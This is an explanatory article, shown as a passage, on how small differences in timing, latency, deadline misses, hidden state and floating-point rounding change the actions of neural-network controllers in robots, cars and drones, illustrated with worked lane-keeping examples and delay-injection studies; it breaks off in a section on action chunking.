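# How small differences in timing and internal state change the outputs of neural-network controllers

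## What does a neural-network controller do at each step, and what can differ between two similar runs?

A neural-network controller is a trained function that turns a machine's sensor readings into commands for its motors, brakes or control surfaces. Engineers use or propose such controllers for robot arms, walking robots, drones, cars and aircraft collision avoidance. They use a network mostly when a hand-written model of the task is poor or when computing the best command from a good model takes too long. In *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, Fink, Adiego and colleagues describe projects at the particle-physics laboratory that range from regulating cooling towers to steering beams.

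Robotics papers usually call the controller a policy. At each step it proposes a command, called the action, which is either a number, such as a steering angle, or a choice from a short list, such as "climb" or "descend". Two runs that look the same to an observer can produce different actions because of details within a single step.

### One control step

At each step, sensors take a reading, the network computes an action from it, and the actuators apply that action. They hold it unchanged until the next action arrives, which control engineers call a zero-order hold.

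The sampling period is the intended time between two readings, which is 20 milliseconds for a controller that runs 50 times a second. Latency is the time from taking a reading to applying the action computed from it. For a camera-guided robot with a sampling period of 100 milliseconds, *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives typical delays of about 30 milliseconds for the image to reach the computer, 5 for processing and 5 for the network, or roughly 40 in total.

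Neither the sampling period nor the latency stays constant, and jitter is the variation in either from step to step. Schwarzmann and Käser (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling-Time Jitter*, express it as a fraction ε of the nominal period, so the actual interval is the period times (1 + ε). Jitter of 10% on a 20-millisecond period means intervals between 18 and 22 milliseconds. They are concerned with the central computer of a modern car, where other tasks interrupt the control task. For robots that run large models, *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) lists the network's own computing time, data transmission, file access, contention for memory and task scheduling as contributors to a fluctuating delay.

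If the new action is not ready when it is due, the step is called a deadline miss. The table shows the steps of an invented controller with a sampling period of 20 milliseconds and a normal latency of 12 milliseconds. Each action is due before the next scheduled reading.

| Step | Reading taken (ms) | Action applied (ms) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12 | on schedule |
| 1 | 20 | 32 | on schedule |
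| 2 | 43 | 55 | reading 3 ms late (sampling jitter) |
| 3 | 60 | 77 | latency of 17 ms instead of 12 (latency jitter) |
| 4 | 80 | none | deadline miss: the action of step 3 stays in force |
| 5 | 100 | 112 | on schedule |

The actuators hold the action of step 3 for 35 milliseconds instead of 20, and by the end the reading it was based on is 52 milliseconds old. Holding the old command is a design choice. In *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints*, Vreman, Pazzaglia and colleagues (2021) also analyse setting the command to zero, and they distinguish systems that kill the late computation from systems that let it finish during the next period. A designer could lengthen the period until misses never occur, but Vreman and colleagues note that ordinary performance may then suffer, so an occasional miss can be preferable. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) warns that frequent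 or consecutive misses can make a control system unstable.

### The two maps and the kinds of network

Many controllers carry numbers from one step to the next as their memory, the hidden state. Write y for the reading, h for the hidden state and a for the action. One step k then consists of two maps:

$$a_k = g(y_k, h_{k-1}), \qquad h_k = f(y_k, h_{k-1}).$$

The map g gives the action, and f gives the hidden state for the next step. The machine's designers include memory because a single reading rarely shows the full situation. An image, for example, shows where a ball is but not how fast it moves. Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) state in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that a controller without memory is suboptimal whenever a single observation does not determine the true state. Memory doesn't always solve this problem, because the history must contain informative measurements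 and training must teach the network to use them (Lee, 2026, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*).

A feedforward network has no h, so it computes the action from only the current reading or a short stack of recent readings that the surrounding software stores. A recurrent network has both maps and updates h at every step.

A generative controller, such as a diffusion or flow model, instead starts from random numbers and refines them over several passes through the network into an action chunk, which is a sequence of future actions from one computation. One reason to use chunks is that computation can be slow. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, cite a robot model with 3 billion parameters that spends 46 milliseconds on just the first stage of its computation, against a sampling period of 20 milliseconds.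 The robot can keep moving through one chunk while it computes the next, but its actions then depend on older sensor readings. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), computing takes 100 milliseconds and the robot acts every 20, so the reading behind successive actions is 100, 120, then 140 milliseconds old. The unexecuted part of a chunk is also a kind of memory, even when the network itself has none, so it belongs in h in the notation above.

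Engineers train these networks in two main ways, which they often combine. In reinforcement learning, the controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and an algorithm adjusts the network to increase a numerical reward. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, often by operating the robot remotely, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded actions. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) write in *LeRobot* that imitation learning is attractive in practice because engineers don't have to design a reward or let the robot try risky actions.

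Both methods tend to train the network to assume a fixed time step. Lee points out that many simulators advance the physics only after the policy has returned its action, so computing takes no simulated time unless somebody models the delay. *Chronos Policy* (Wang, Clark and Song, 2026) notes that many imitation-learning methods convert demonstrations into sequences at a fixed rate and use position in the sequence to represent time. A network trained this way has no input that would show that the interval between steps had grown longer.

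### Three sources of difference

Two runs of the same trained network can lead to different actions in situations that look the same. This can happen because the readings were taken at different times, the network's stored internal state differed, or the arithmetic was carried out differently.

The meaning of a sensor reading depends on its timing. Wang and colleagues use the example of a robot that grasps objects from a conveyor belt. If an object has shifted by 10 millimetres between two images, it is moving at 0.5 metres per second if the images were taken 20 milliseconds apart, but only 0.05 metres per second if they were taken 200 milliseconds apart, even though the pixels can be identical in both cases. Timing also matters after the controller has computed an action, because the machine's state has changed by the time a late action takes effect. For this reason, *RobustRLlib* (2026),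 a software library for testing trained controllers under changed conditions, implements three separate disturbances: a delayed reading, a delayed action, and a change in how long each action lasts.

A controller with memory chooses its action based on earlier readings as well as the current one. Two runs can therefore reach the same reading y with different internal states h, and g may then return different actions. Timing can cause such a difference in h. In the linear controllers that Vreman and colleagues study, a computation that is killed for missing its deadline leaves the internal state at its old value. Under the same rule, a recurrent network that missed one deadline would not add that step's reading to its memory, and the omission would carry over into later steps, even where the two runs' readings match.

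Arithmetic is the least visible of the three. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network adds up thousands of products in each layer, and different processors or software versions may group them differently. The same network can then produce different outputs from the same input, which engineers call numerical nondeterminism. The discrepancy usually starts in the last digits.

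Generative controllers have a further source of difference, which is the random numbers they start from. These are deliberate, and a tester can repeat them by fixing the random seed, so it is simplest to count them as part of the input. If the tester doesn't fix the seed, the effects of the random numbers mix with those of the other three sources and hide them.

### One action or the whole path

A controller's sensitivity can mean how much one action changes when the input to one call of the network changes slightly, or how much the machine's path changes when the controller and the machine run as a closed loop, in which each action affects the next reading. Fink and colleagues call the first a static property and the second a feedback-loop property, and researchers use different mathematical tools to study each.

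For a single call, the basic measure is the gain, or Lipschitz constant: the largest ratio of change in the action to change in the input. With x for the reading and the hidden state together,

$$L = \max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\|g(x) - g(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}.$$

The maximum can be taken over all inputs or only over those near one input of interest. In both cases L describes the worst case, and most small changes move the action by less. Computing L from a network's weights is a separate and harder problem.

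Gain alone does not suit a controller that picks from a list, since the choice either flips or stays. Such a network typically gives each option a score and takes the highest. The decision margin is the lead of the chosen option over the runner-up:

$$m(x) = s_{\text{best}}(x) - s_{\text{second}}(x).$$

If no score has a gain above L, an input change of size δ can raise a rival score by at most Lδ and lower the leading score by at most Lδ. The choice therefore stays the same as long as δ is smaller than m/(2L), where m is the leader's margin. When the margin is nearly zero, a rounding error in the last digit can change the choice from "climb" to "descend".

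These differences in output don't by themselves determine how far the path changes. A self-driving car travelling at 10 metres per second, with 2.7 metres between its axles, changes heading at the rate (v/ℓ) tan φ, where v is the speed, ℓ the distance between the axles and φ the steering angle. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) uses the same formula for a taxiing aircraft. If a fault turns the front wheels by 5 degrees for a single 20-millisecond step, which is a big error for one call, the car's heading shifts by about 0.4 degrees and it drifts sideways at 6 or 7 centimetres per second. If the steering straightens the car out over the following half second, it ends up about 3 centimetres off at most.

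Now the same car approaches a traffic island, and the controller steers away from the island's midline with a low gain, 0.1 radians of steering per metre of offset. In one run the car starts 1 centimetre to the left of the midline, and in the other 1 centimetre to the right. The first commands in the two runs differ by about a tenth of a degree. But each command moves the car further towards the side it is already on, so the next measured offset is larger, and so is the next command. In the small-angle version of the formula, the gap grows almost sevenfold every second (Lyapunov exponents measure this kind of growth), and after three seconds the two cars are about 3 metres apart, on opposite sides of the island. Passing on either side may be fine, but a test that compared single actions would have shown almost no difference between the runs.

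Small differences in timing can also change how a loop behaves. Schwarzmann and Käser calculate that a constant 10% jitter changes two settings of a standard industrial controller by about 10%, which agrees with a rule of thumb that jitter up to that size is acceptable. Varying jitter can do more harm. Schwarzmann and Lunze (2026), in *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter*, present a loop that is stable when every interval is 15% too long or every interval is 15% too short, but diverges when long and short intervals alternate. That controller is linear and contains no neural network, so the effect does not come from a trained function. Testing each disturbance separately can therefore miss a harmful sequence of disturbances.

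### When variation is a danger, and when it is the right answer

In a safety-critical machine, the first problem is that test results may not predict performance when timing changes. Wang and colleagues trained a diffusion policy for a simulated version of the conveyor task. It succeeded in 73.1% of trials with the timing it had seen in training, 15.6% with moderate changes in observation timing, and 1.8% with computing delays of up to 200 milliseconds. Tests run only under the training conditions would have missed these drops. The researchers were promoting a rival design and chose a task in which timing matters a great deal, so these figures should not be taken as typical of robots. On a task that involves pivoting an object by contact, the ordinary policy still succeeded in 51.3% of trials under delays of up to 200 milliseconds.

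Faults also become hard to reproduce. An engineer who replays the recorded images after an accident may get a harmless action, because the recording lacks the capture times, the hidden state or the order in which the numbers were added. And averages hide rare events. If a dangerous action occurs once in 10,000 runs, 1,000 test runs have about a 90% chance of missing it, while a fleet that makes 10,000 runs a day will produce it once a day on average.

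A different action is a fault only if the physical situation doesn't justify the difference. A controller that gave the same action for every reading would have a gain of zero and would be useless. The faster object on the belt requires an earlier grasp, and a robot arm that has sensed a heavier load should push harder on the next step even if the camera image is the same. The cleanest check is to compare two runs that are identical except for one small, known difference, and ask whether that difference would also change the best action given the full state of the machine and its surroundings.

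Rounding errors don't change which action is right, since nothing in the world has changed. Latency may. If an action will take effect 200 milliseconds from now, it should suit the machine's position at that moment, so it may well differ from the right action for an immediate response. For this reason, the network that Wang and colleagues propose takes the intended execution time as an input. On the conveyor, the ordinary policy wrongly proposed the same actions under delay as it would have without it.

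## How can a few milliseconds change the action?

A change in timing affects the action by changing the network's inputs. If a reading arrives 10 milliseconds late, the machine has moved a little further, and any speed that the software calculates from successive readings may be wrong. The network multiplies the difference in input by its gain near the current input. This usually changes the command slightly. But when the command is close to a threshold, or two options have nearly equal scores, the same small difference can make the machine take a different action.

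### A lane-keeping example

Suppose a car's lane-keeping network computes the steering command

$$u = -(3e + 4v),$$

where e is the car's offset from the lane centre in metres and v its sideways drift in metres per second. A real network has far more weights, but for small changes around one input it behaves much like a formula of this kind. The camera measures only e. The software estimates v by subtracting the previous offset from the current one and dividing by the nominal sampling period, 50 milliseconds.

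The car drifts at a steady 0.5 metres per second. One reading gives an offset of 0.175 metres, and the next, 50 milliseconds later, gives 0.20. The software correctly estimates the drift and issues a command of −2.6. If the second reading comes 10 milliseconds late, the car has reached 0.205 metres, but the software still divides the change in offset by 50 milliseconds. It therefore estimates a drift of 0.6 metres per second, and the command becomes −3.015. Of the 0.415 change in the command, 0.4 comes from the wrong speed estimate. Only the remaining 0.015 is justified, because the car really has moved another 5 millimetres. If an emergency rule takes over whenever the command exceeds 2.8 in magnitude, the late reading triggers it, and a delay of just under 5 milliseconds would have been enough.

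| What happened | Offset e (m) | Estimated drift v (m/s) | Command u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on time | 0.200 | 0.5 | −2.600 |
| Reading 10 ms late, software divides by 50 ms | 0.205 | 0.6 | −3.015 |
| Reading 10 ms late, software divides by the true 60 ms | 0.205 | 0.5 | −2.615 |
| One image lost, software uses the next and divides by 50 ms | 0.225 | 1.0 | −4.675 |
| One image lost, software reuses the previous one | 0.175 | 0.0 | −0.525 |

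A single lost image can therefore double the apparent drift or make it vanish, depending on how the software fills the gap. For a reading that comes δ late in a nominal period T, the error in the estimated speed is

$$\hat v - v = v\,\frac{\delta}{T}.$$

With a period of 20 milliseconds, the same 10 milliseconds of lateness would overstate the drift by half. Sampling more often usually helps a controller, but it makes this error larger unless the jitter also shrinks. A late reading also causes a second error when the next reading is on time. With a 50-millisecond period, that next reading comes only 40 milliseconds after the late one, and the estimated drift falls to 0.4. The command jumps one way and then the other, even though the car has moved smoothly.

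On real machines the intervals can be much less regular than this. In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*, Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer (2026) describe a miniature car that sends camera images over Wi-Fi to a desktop computer, which runs the network and sends commands back. They set the system to record 10 images a second, but it recorded 7.5 to 7.9, with individual gaps of up to 1.04 seconds. A network that calculated speeds from the differences between those images, assuming they were 100 milliseconds apart, would overstate the speeds by about 30% on average. They recommend using timestamps instead of assuming a fixed step, the correction in the third row of the table. Their own network uses only the latest image, so it avoids the problem.

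Many networks receive a stack of recent readings instead of an explicit speed, and learn during training to infer speed from the differences between readings. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplies a drone's network with the last 32 observations. The division by the time step is then implicit in the trained weights, and a timestamp can't correct it unless the designers trained the network to use one. The spacing of images also limits what a network can infer at high speed. The drone in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) takes 60 images a second, so it travels about 7 centimetres between images at 4 metres per second and 11 at 6.5. As speed rose, the performance of its image-based networks fell further below that of the controllers they had learned from. The paper suggests this is probably because the networks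 receive less information per metre flown and have less time to make corrections.

Calculating speed from the difference between position readings also magnifies measurement noise. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026) worked with a $300 walking robot whose motors report only their positions. The position noise was about 0.1 radians, and dividing the differences by a 40-millisecond step produced noise of 3.17 radians per second in the joint speeds. The researchers had found that strong noise in the joint readings disturbed the gait more than setting all the readings to zero, so they sent the network zeros instead of the measured speeds.

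### Old readings

A controller whose steps are perfectly regular still acts on old information. If a car travels at speed v and L seconds pass between the reading and the action, the car has moved by vL when the action takes effect. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, apply the same reasoning to the heading, which is off by the turning rate times L, and to the stopping distance:

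$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a_{\max}} + vL,$$

where a_max is the strongest braking available. At 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 8.3 metres to stop, and a latency of 100 milliseconds adds another metre. The position error reaches the full vL only if the controller makes no allowance for the delay. A network that trained with the delay present can learn to aim ahead.

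The network's computing time can be a poor guide to L. In the miniature car of Couto and colleagues, the median time from taking the image to driving the motors was 59.5 milliseconds, of which the network took 2.5. The decoded image waited 13 milliseconds in the desktop computer before inference. The longest delays came from the radio link that carries commands back to the car. It usually took 3.4 milliseconds, but one time in twenty it took more than 65, and once it took 235.

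In large driving models, the delay between a camera image and the resulting plan is measured in tenths of a second. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes road tests of DriveVA, a model that had to deliver each plan within 1.2 seconds. Its median inference time met the limit when the vehicle was parked. On the test loop, the median time from the newest camera image to the finished plan was 1.5 seconds, in which a car at 20 kilometres per hour covers about 8 metres. If a network compares two images, the delay is longer when measured from the older one. For DriveVLA-W0, another model in the same tests, that delay was 2.01 seconds at the 95th percentile.

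A controller can also run at regular intervals while using old readings, so logging only the times of its steps does not show the delay. In *Reflex*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to catch thrown boxes. The controller ran every 20 milliseconds, with a 99th-percentile interval of 20.9 milliseconds, but the camera information it used was 69 milliseconds old at the median and 94 at the 99th percentile.

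### Sensors with different delays

A machine with several sensors may combine readings taken at different moments. *AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons: cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) run at different rates, other tasks compete for computing time, and sensors sometimes fail. If the lidar scan is 100 milliseconds older than the image, a car crossing at 15 metres per second appears in two places 1.5 metres apart. Detectors trained on well-synchronised recordings then report objects in the wrong places.

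Software can correct for the motion of the vehicle that carries the sensors, which realigns buildings and parked cars but not other moving traffic. To address this, *AsyncBEV* estimates a velocity for each patch of the scene from above and multiplies it by the time offset between the sensors. With an offset of half a second, this improved a standard detection score for moving objects by 16.6% with one detector and 11.9% with another, compared with correcting for the vehicle's own motion alone. But the method needs to know the offset, and offsets differ even between cameras of the same system. *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) reports that three cameras needed shifts of 30, 50 and 65 milliseconds to align best with the lidar.

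The harm also depends on which sensor is late. In *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems* (2023), a lidar delay of 0.3 seconds cut the robustness score of two object trackers by nearly 60%, while the same delay in the camera cut it by 10 to 20%. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) froze a share of the frames and found that detection worsened in proportion to that share. All these studies measure detection or tracking, with no vehicle acting on the result. They show that mismatched timing changes a driving controller's input, but they don't measure how often it changes the controller's action.

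### Deadline misses and held commands

When a controller misses a deadline, many machines keep applying the last command. The four-legged robot with an arm in *SLIM* (2025) has a slow network that interprets camera images and a fast one that moves the legs. The slow network usually takes about 20 milliseconds and sometimes 40. When its command is late, the fast network reuses the previous one and keeps running at 50 steps a second, which gave a steadier gait. The miniature car of Couto and colleagues also holds its last safe command, but a timer in the car sets the speed to zero after 500 milliseconds without a new one. The timer fired during the longest gap between images, and the car coasted until they resumed. The car travelled at 0.15 metres per second and had no collisions in twelve sessions.

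The error from holding a command is the difference between the old command and the one that should have replaced it, and its size depends on what the machine is doing. Xu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, argue that a miss in a steady state can have very different consequences from a miss during a critical manoeuvre with large, rapid corrections. In the lane-keeping example, a car with a steady drift of 0.5 metres per second needs a command that changes by 0.075 per step, so one miss has little effect. If the car is swerving hard enough to change its drift by 0.3 metres per second within one step, the held command is off by about 1.2. A rule that allows one miss in any ten steps treats both cases alike. Xu and colleagues therefore propose judging a pattern of misses by how far it takes the machine from the path it would have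 followed without them.

*LoComposition* (2026) provides indirect support for this view in walking robots. It compares two networks for the same four-legged robot. One learned a bounding gait that leaves all four feet off the ground for 22 to 26% of the time, and the other a trot that always keeps at least one foot down. In simulation, they followed the commanded speed about equally well without delay, but an extra 20 milliseconds before each action raised the speed error from 0.19 to 0.26 for the trot and from 0.17 to 0.47 for the bounding gait. A robot in the air can't push against anything, so it has to get its landing right beforehand. On the real robot, the bounding gait failed all five attempts at a course of two platforms and a ramp, while the trot succeeded in four of five. The paper names sensitivity to timing as a likely reason, although the bounding gait also exceeded the motors'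 limits far more often. The added delay was the same at every step, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a late action at a particular moment.

### Phase lag and the actions already under way

A delay does more harm when the motion is fast. If a movement repeats f times a second, a delay of L seconds makes the response lag by 360·f·L degrees of the cycle, which control engineers call phase lag. Weddington and colleagues measured a delay of 76 milliseconds in their robot's motors, which is a lag of 27 degrees for a movement that repeats once a second and 82 degrees at three times a second. Above three times a second, the motors no longer followed the commands well. At a lag of 180 degrees, a correction arrives when the error has already changed sign, so it pushes the machine further off. Phase lag is the usual reason a delayed controller starts to swing from side to side. Smoothing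 the commands with a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes, can make the problem worse. Lee points out that such filters add their own lag and don't correct timing jitter.

Delay also means the current reading no longer contains everything the controller needs. For the lane-keeping car, let u be a sideways acceleration in metres per second squared. Suppose a command takes effect 100 milliseconds after the reading, so two earlier commands have not yet taken effect. The reading is an offset of 0.20 metres and a drift of 0.5 metres per second.

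If both pending commands are zero, the car will be at 0.25 metres with the same drift when the new command takes effect, and the formula gives −2.75. If both are −2.6, the car's drift will have slowed to 0.24 metres per second and the car will be at 0.237 metres, so the right command is −1.67. A network that receives only the reading must return the same value in both cases. If it returns −2.6, the correction is much too strong in the second case, and the car overshoots and may have to steer back.

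The remedy is to add the pending actions to the input. With s for the machine's state and a delay of k steps, the augmented state, as Weddington and colleagues write it, is

$$\tilde s_t = (s_t,\, a_{t-1},\, a_{t-2},\, \dots,\, a_{t-k}).$$

The same step appears in classical control. For a linear machine with a delay D shorter than the sampling period T, Xu and colleagues give

$$x_{k+1} = \Phi x_k + \Gamma_1(D)\,u_{k-1} + \Gamma_0(D)\,u_k.$$

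Φ describes how the machine would move by itself. The old command acts for the first D seconds of the period, which gives the term with Γ₁, and the new command acts for the rest. Because the next state depends on the previous command as well as on x_k, the delayed system's state is the pair (x_k, u_{k−1}) instead of x_k alone. An engineer can then design a controller by the usual methods, but with a larger state.

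Drone researchers use this in practice. *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation* (2026) describes a network that receives a queue of its own past commands, each with one number for thrust and three for rotation. The queue has to cover the longest expected delay:

$$N_a = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{longest delay}}{\text{time step}} \right\rfloor + 2.$$

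With a longest delay of 40 milliseconds and 60 steps a second, that makes four commands, or 16 extra inputs.

A queue works best when the delay is constant. If the delay varies and the network has no measure of it, the same list of pending actions can lead to different positions. The drone in *SkyDreamer* (2025) reduces this variation by attaching an intended execution time to every motor command and sending it early enough that an occasional slow computation doesn't make it late. A queue also contains no information about things the machine doesn't control, such as the flight of a thrown box, so Jia and colleagues supplied the age of the latest observation of the box as a separate input when they trained the catching controller.

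### Steep slopes and thin margins

So far the network has multiplied its input by fixed numbers, 3 and 4, but in a trained network these multipliers can vary with the input. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass on a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of inputs into regions and computes the action in each region using a linear formula with its own multipliers. When the input crosses a boundary between regions, some units switch on or off and the formula changes.

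Add one such unit to the lane-keeping network, so that it computes

$$u = -(3e + 4v) - 20\,\max(0,\; v - 0.55).$$

At the true drift of 0.5 metres per second, the extra unit is off and does not affect the command. When the reading is 10 milliseconds late, the estimated drift is 0.6, which is past the bend, and the extra unit changes the command from −3.015 to −4.015. The gain with respect to v is 4 below the bend and 24 above it, so an engineer who measured the gain only at 0.5 would not have seen the increase. Several of the robots described above, including those of Jia and colleagues and Weddington and colleagues, use exponential linear units, which bend smoothly, so the slope still changes, but gradually.

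For walking robots, the local gain may depend on which feet are on the ground. *Mind the Phase* (2026) separates the moments when most feet support the body from those when most are swinging forward. It argues that a network that responds much more strongly in one condition may also move the joints differently there, and it looks for this difference in small, rapid joint oscillations. If so, the same few milliseconds would change the action more at some points of a stride than at others, because of the network as well as the mechanics.

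When a controller chooses from a list of actions, changing its input in some directions reduces the decision margin much faster than in others. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, studied such directions in networks that play Atari video games (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal model of such a task). She calls a direction highly sensitive if small shifts of the input along it greatly reduce the expected reward over the whole game, while random shifts of the same size barely affect it. She also considered making this comparison by whether the chosen action changes, but a different action isn't necessarily worse.

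A linear network shows why such directions exist. Each action's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights w_b for action b. Shifting the input by a small multiple ε of w_b raises the score of b by ε‖w_b‖². A random shift of the same length typically changes it by only ε‖w_b‖²/√n, where n is the number of inputs. For an image with 10,000 pixels, that is a hundred times less. The difference arises because small changes that all favour b add up, while random ones mostly cancel. If b is a bad choice in many situations and the best action leads by a limited margin, a modest shift along w_b can make the controller choose b instead.

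In the game-playing networks, changing the input in a direction that Korkmaz had computed from one situation was also harmful in other situations, and in several cases in other games. She had searched for the worst direction, and a late image may not shift the input that way. But unlike random noise, lateness changes the image mainly along the edges of moving objects, which the network often relies on to choose an action. Adding random noise to images is therefore a weak test of sensitivity to timing.

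### Experiments with injected delay

Researchers can measure the combined effect of all these mechanisms by adding a known delay to a working controller. Weng and Yun did this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a network that drives using a single camera. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the car completed between 92 and 100% of its routes, depending on the version of the network. At 150 milliseconds collisions became frequent, and at 200 the car completed at most 8% of its routes. These percentages are coarse because each version drove only 12 times per setting. For delays of 100 milliseconds or more, the researchers also lengthened the control period to match the delay, so at 200 milliseconds the car chose a new command 5 times a second instead of 20. The drop in completed routes therefore can't be attributed to old information alone.

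A similar collapse occurs without a neural network. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) tested a conventional lane-keeping program in the same simulator, in 180 runs at 30 kilometres per hour. They kept the program fixed and delayed the video or the commands. As the video delay rose from 150 to 225 milliseconds, the share of completed routes fell from 100% to below 50%, and the car began to oscillate. Delaying the commands as well brought failure on sooner. This suggests that phase lag in the control loop is enough to cause such a collapse, so a sudden collapse does not prove that a neural network is unusually sensitive.

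Couto and colleagues found a much milder effect in a simulated copy of their miniature car. They delayed the images by up to 300 milliseconds, and the car never left its route. On the most sensitive route, which has two turns in quick succession, the average error grew from 2.5 centimetres to 11 or 12. Speed explains much of the contrast. At 0.15 metres per second, the miniature car moves less than 5 centimetres in 300 milliseconds, whereas a car at 30 kilometres per hour moves 1.25 metres in 150 milliseconds, so a delay tolerance is hard to interpret without the speed at which it was measured. The researchers also note that they injected a constant delay, while the real delay comes in bursts. Khalil and Kwon left out jitter as well, so we can't tell from either experiment how much irregular timing adds to the effect of a given average delay.

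A robot must react quickly to catch a thrown box. In simulation, Jia and colleagues delayed the camera input to their humanoid and ran 640 throws at each setting. They compared their controller, trained with random delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds, with one trained without them.

| Added delay (ms) | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes caught (%), trained with random delays | 88.4 | 87.2 | 83.0 | 72.7 | 60.9 | 32.3 | 19.7 |
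| Boxes caught (%), trained without | 80.8 | 79.1 | 71.7 | 65.8 | 50.8 | 27.0 | 11.1 |

The first 20 milliseconds of delay barely reduced the number of catches, but the next hundred eliminated more than half of them. The real robot's delay, about 69 milliseconds, falls in the range where catches drop quickly as delay increases. Repeated tests of the same setting differed by up to 6 points and the researchers trained each controller only once, so the benefit of training with delays is less certain than the decline seen in both controllers. When the controller received exact measurements of the box instead of images, tripling the total delay from 40 to 120 milliseconds reduced catches from 88.3% to 76.4%. With images, the same increase reduced them from 88.4% to 60.9%. This comparison indicates that most of the loss arose in the part of the network that infers the box's motion from successive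 images.

Some controllers tolerate delay because they make little use of the delayed readings. Weddington and colleagues replayed recorded observations to two walking networks and made the joint readings up to 320 milliseconds older than in training. A recurrent network kept its rhythm and most of its stride, while a feedforward network's leg movements shrank to about a third of the recurrent network's. The recurrent network was generating the rhythm internally. On the real robot, only 6 of the recurrent network's 60 inputs came from sensors, and these measured the body's rotation and tilt. That makes it steady, but a leg that catches on something can influence its next action only by tilting or turning the body. Because the replayed observations did not respond to the networks' actions, the delay test cannot show whether either robot would have stayed upright.

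Whether a machine moves during a delay can matter more than how long the delay lasts. *Homeward* (2026) presents a method that restores a robot arm's camera images to the view it had in training, which takes 0.21 seconds each time the arm's network computes new actions. To test the effect of such a delay, the researchers added 0.25 seconds in simulation. When the arm held still during the delay, the success rate with the method changed by between −3.7 and +1.2 percentage points. When the arm kept moving and the network worked from images and joint positions that were 0.25 seconds old, even networks without the restoration step lost 15 to 48 points. These networks plan several actions at once, and a plan based on an old position repeats movements the arm has already made.

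## Why do robots that plan several actions at once change plans when inference is late?

A robot that plans its actions in sequences, called action chunks, computes the next chunk from newer images while it carries out the current one. The new chunk may reach the same goal by a different route. If the new chunk arrives late, the robot is already partway along the old route when its commands change.

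### Why the models produce chunks

Chunks keep a robot moving while a slow network computes, and they also help with flaws in the demonstrations. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions brief pauses and tremors in the recorded movements. A network that copies one action at a time can get stuck at a pause, because the image looks the same at the start and end of the pause. A chunk that spans the pause also contains the movement that follows.

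Engineers describe chunked control with three numbers. The prediction horizon H is the number of actions in a chunk. The execution horizon s is the number of actions the robot carries out between the start of one computation and the start of the next. The delay d is the number of whole control steps between taking a reading and having the chunk computed from it:

$$d = \left\lfloor \frac{\text{latency}}{\text{control step}} \right\rfloor.$$

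On the two-armed robot that Black and colleagues tested, a chunk held 50 actions of 20 milliseconds each, the robot executed 25 of them per computation, and the delay was about 6 steps. If the robot is never to run out of actions, the numbers must satisfy

$$d \le s \le H - d,$$

because a new computation can't start until the last one has finished, and the old chunk must last until the new one is ready. Within these limits, a long execution horizon makes the robot slow to respond to new images, while a short one gives it more occasions to change plans.

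In synchronous inference, the simplest arrangement, the robot finishes its actions, then stops and waits for the next chunk. The stops slow the robot down and change how the arm moves, which puts the network in situations that were not in its training data. In asynchronous inference, the computer starts on the next chunk while the robot is still moving. SmolVLA, a small open robot model released in 2025, works this way, and its software switches to each new chunk as soon as it is ready. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this naive asynchronous inference because nothing makes the new chunk fit the old one.

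### How one scene yields several plans

Two successive chunks can disagree even when the scene has hardly changed, because flow and diffusion models start each one from fresh random numbers. A flow model refines this noise in n small steps. At each step the network takes the half-finished chunk A, the reading y and the progress τ, which runs from 0 to 1, and returns a direction v in which to move every number in the chunk:

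$$A^{\tau + 1/n} = A^{\tau} + \tfrac{1}{n}\, v(A^{\tau}, y, \tau).$$

Diffusion models work in a similar way. The noise is there so that one network can represent several correct answers. If half the demonstrators reached over an obstacle and half reached under it, a network trained to give a single answer would tend towards the average path and hit the obstacle.

A plan with only one number shows how this works. Let +1 mean passing above the obstacle and −1 passing below, with both equally common in the demonstrations. A perfectly trained flow model then has the direction

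$$v(x, \tau) = \frac{\tanh\!\big(\tau x/(1-\tau)^2\big) - x}{1 - \tau}.$$

With five refinement steps, two nearly equal random starts end in opposite plans:

| Random start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
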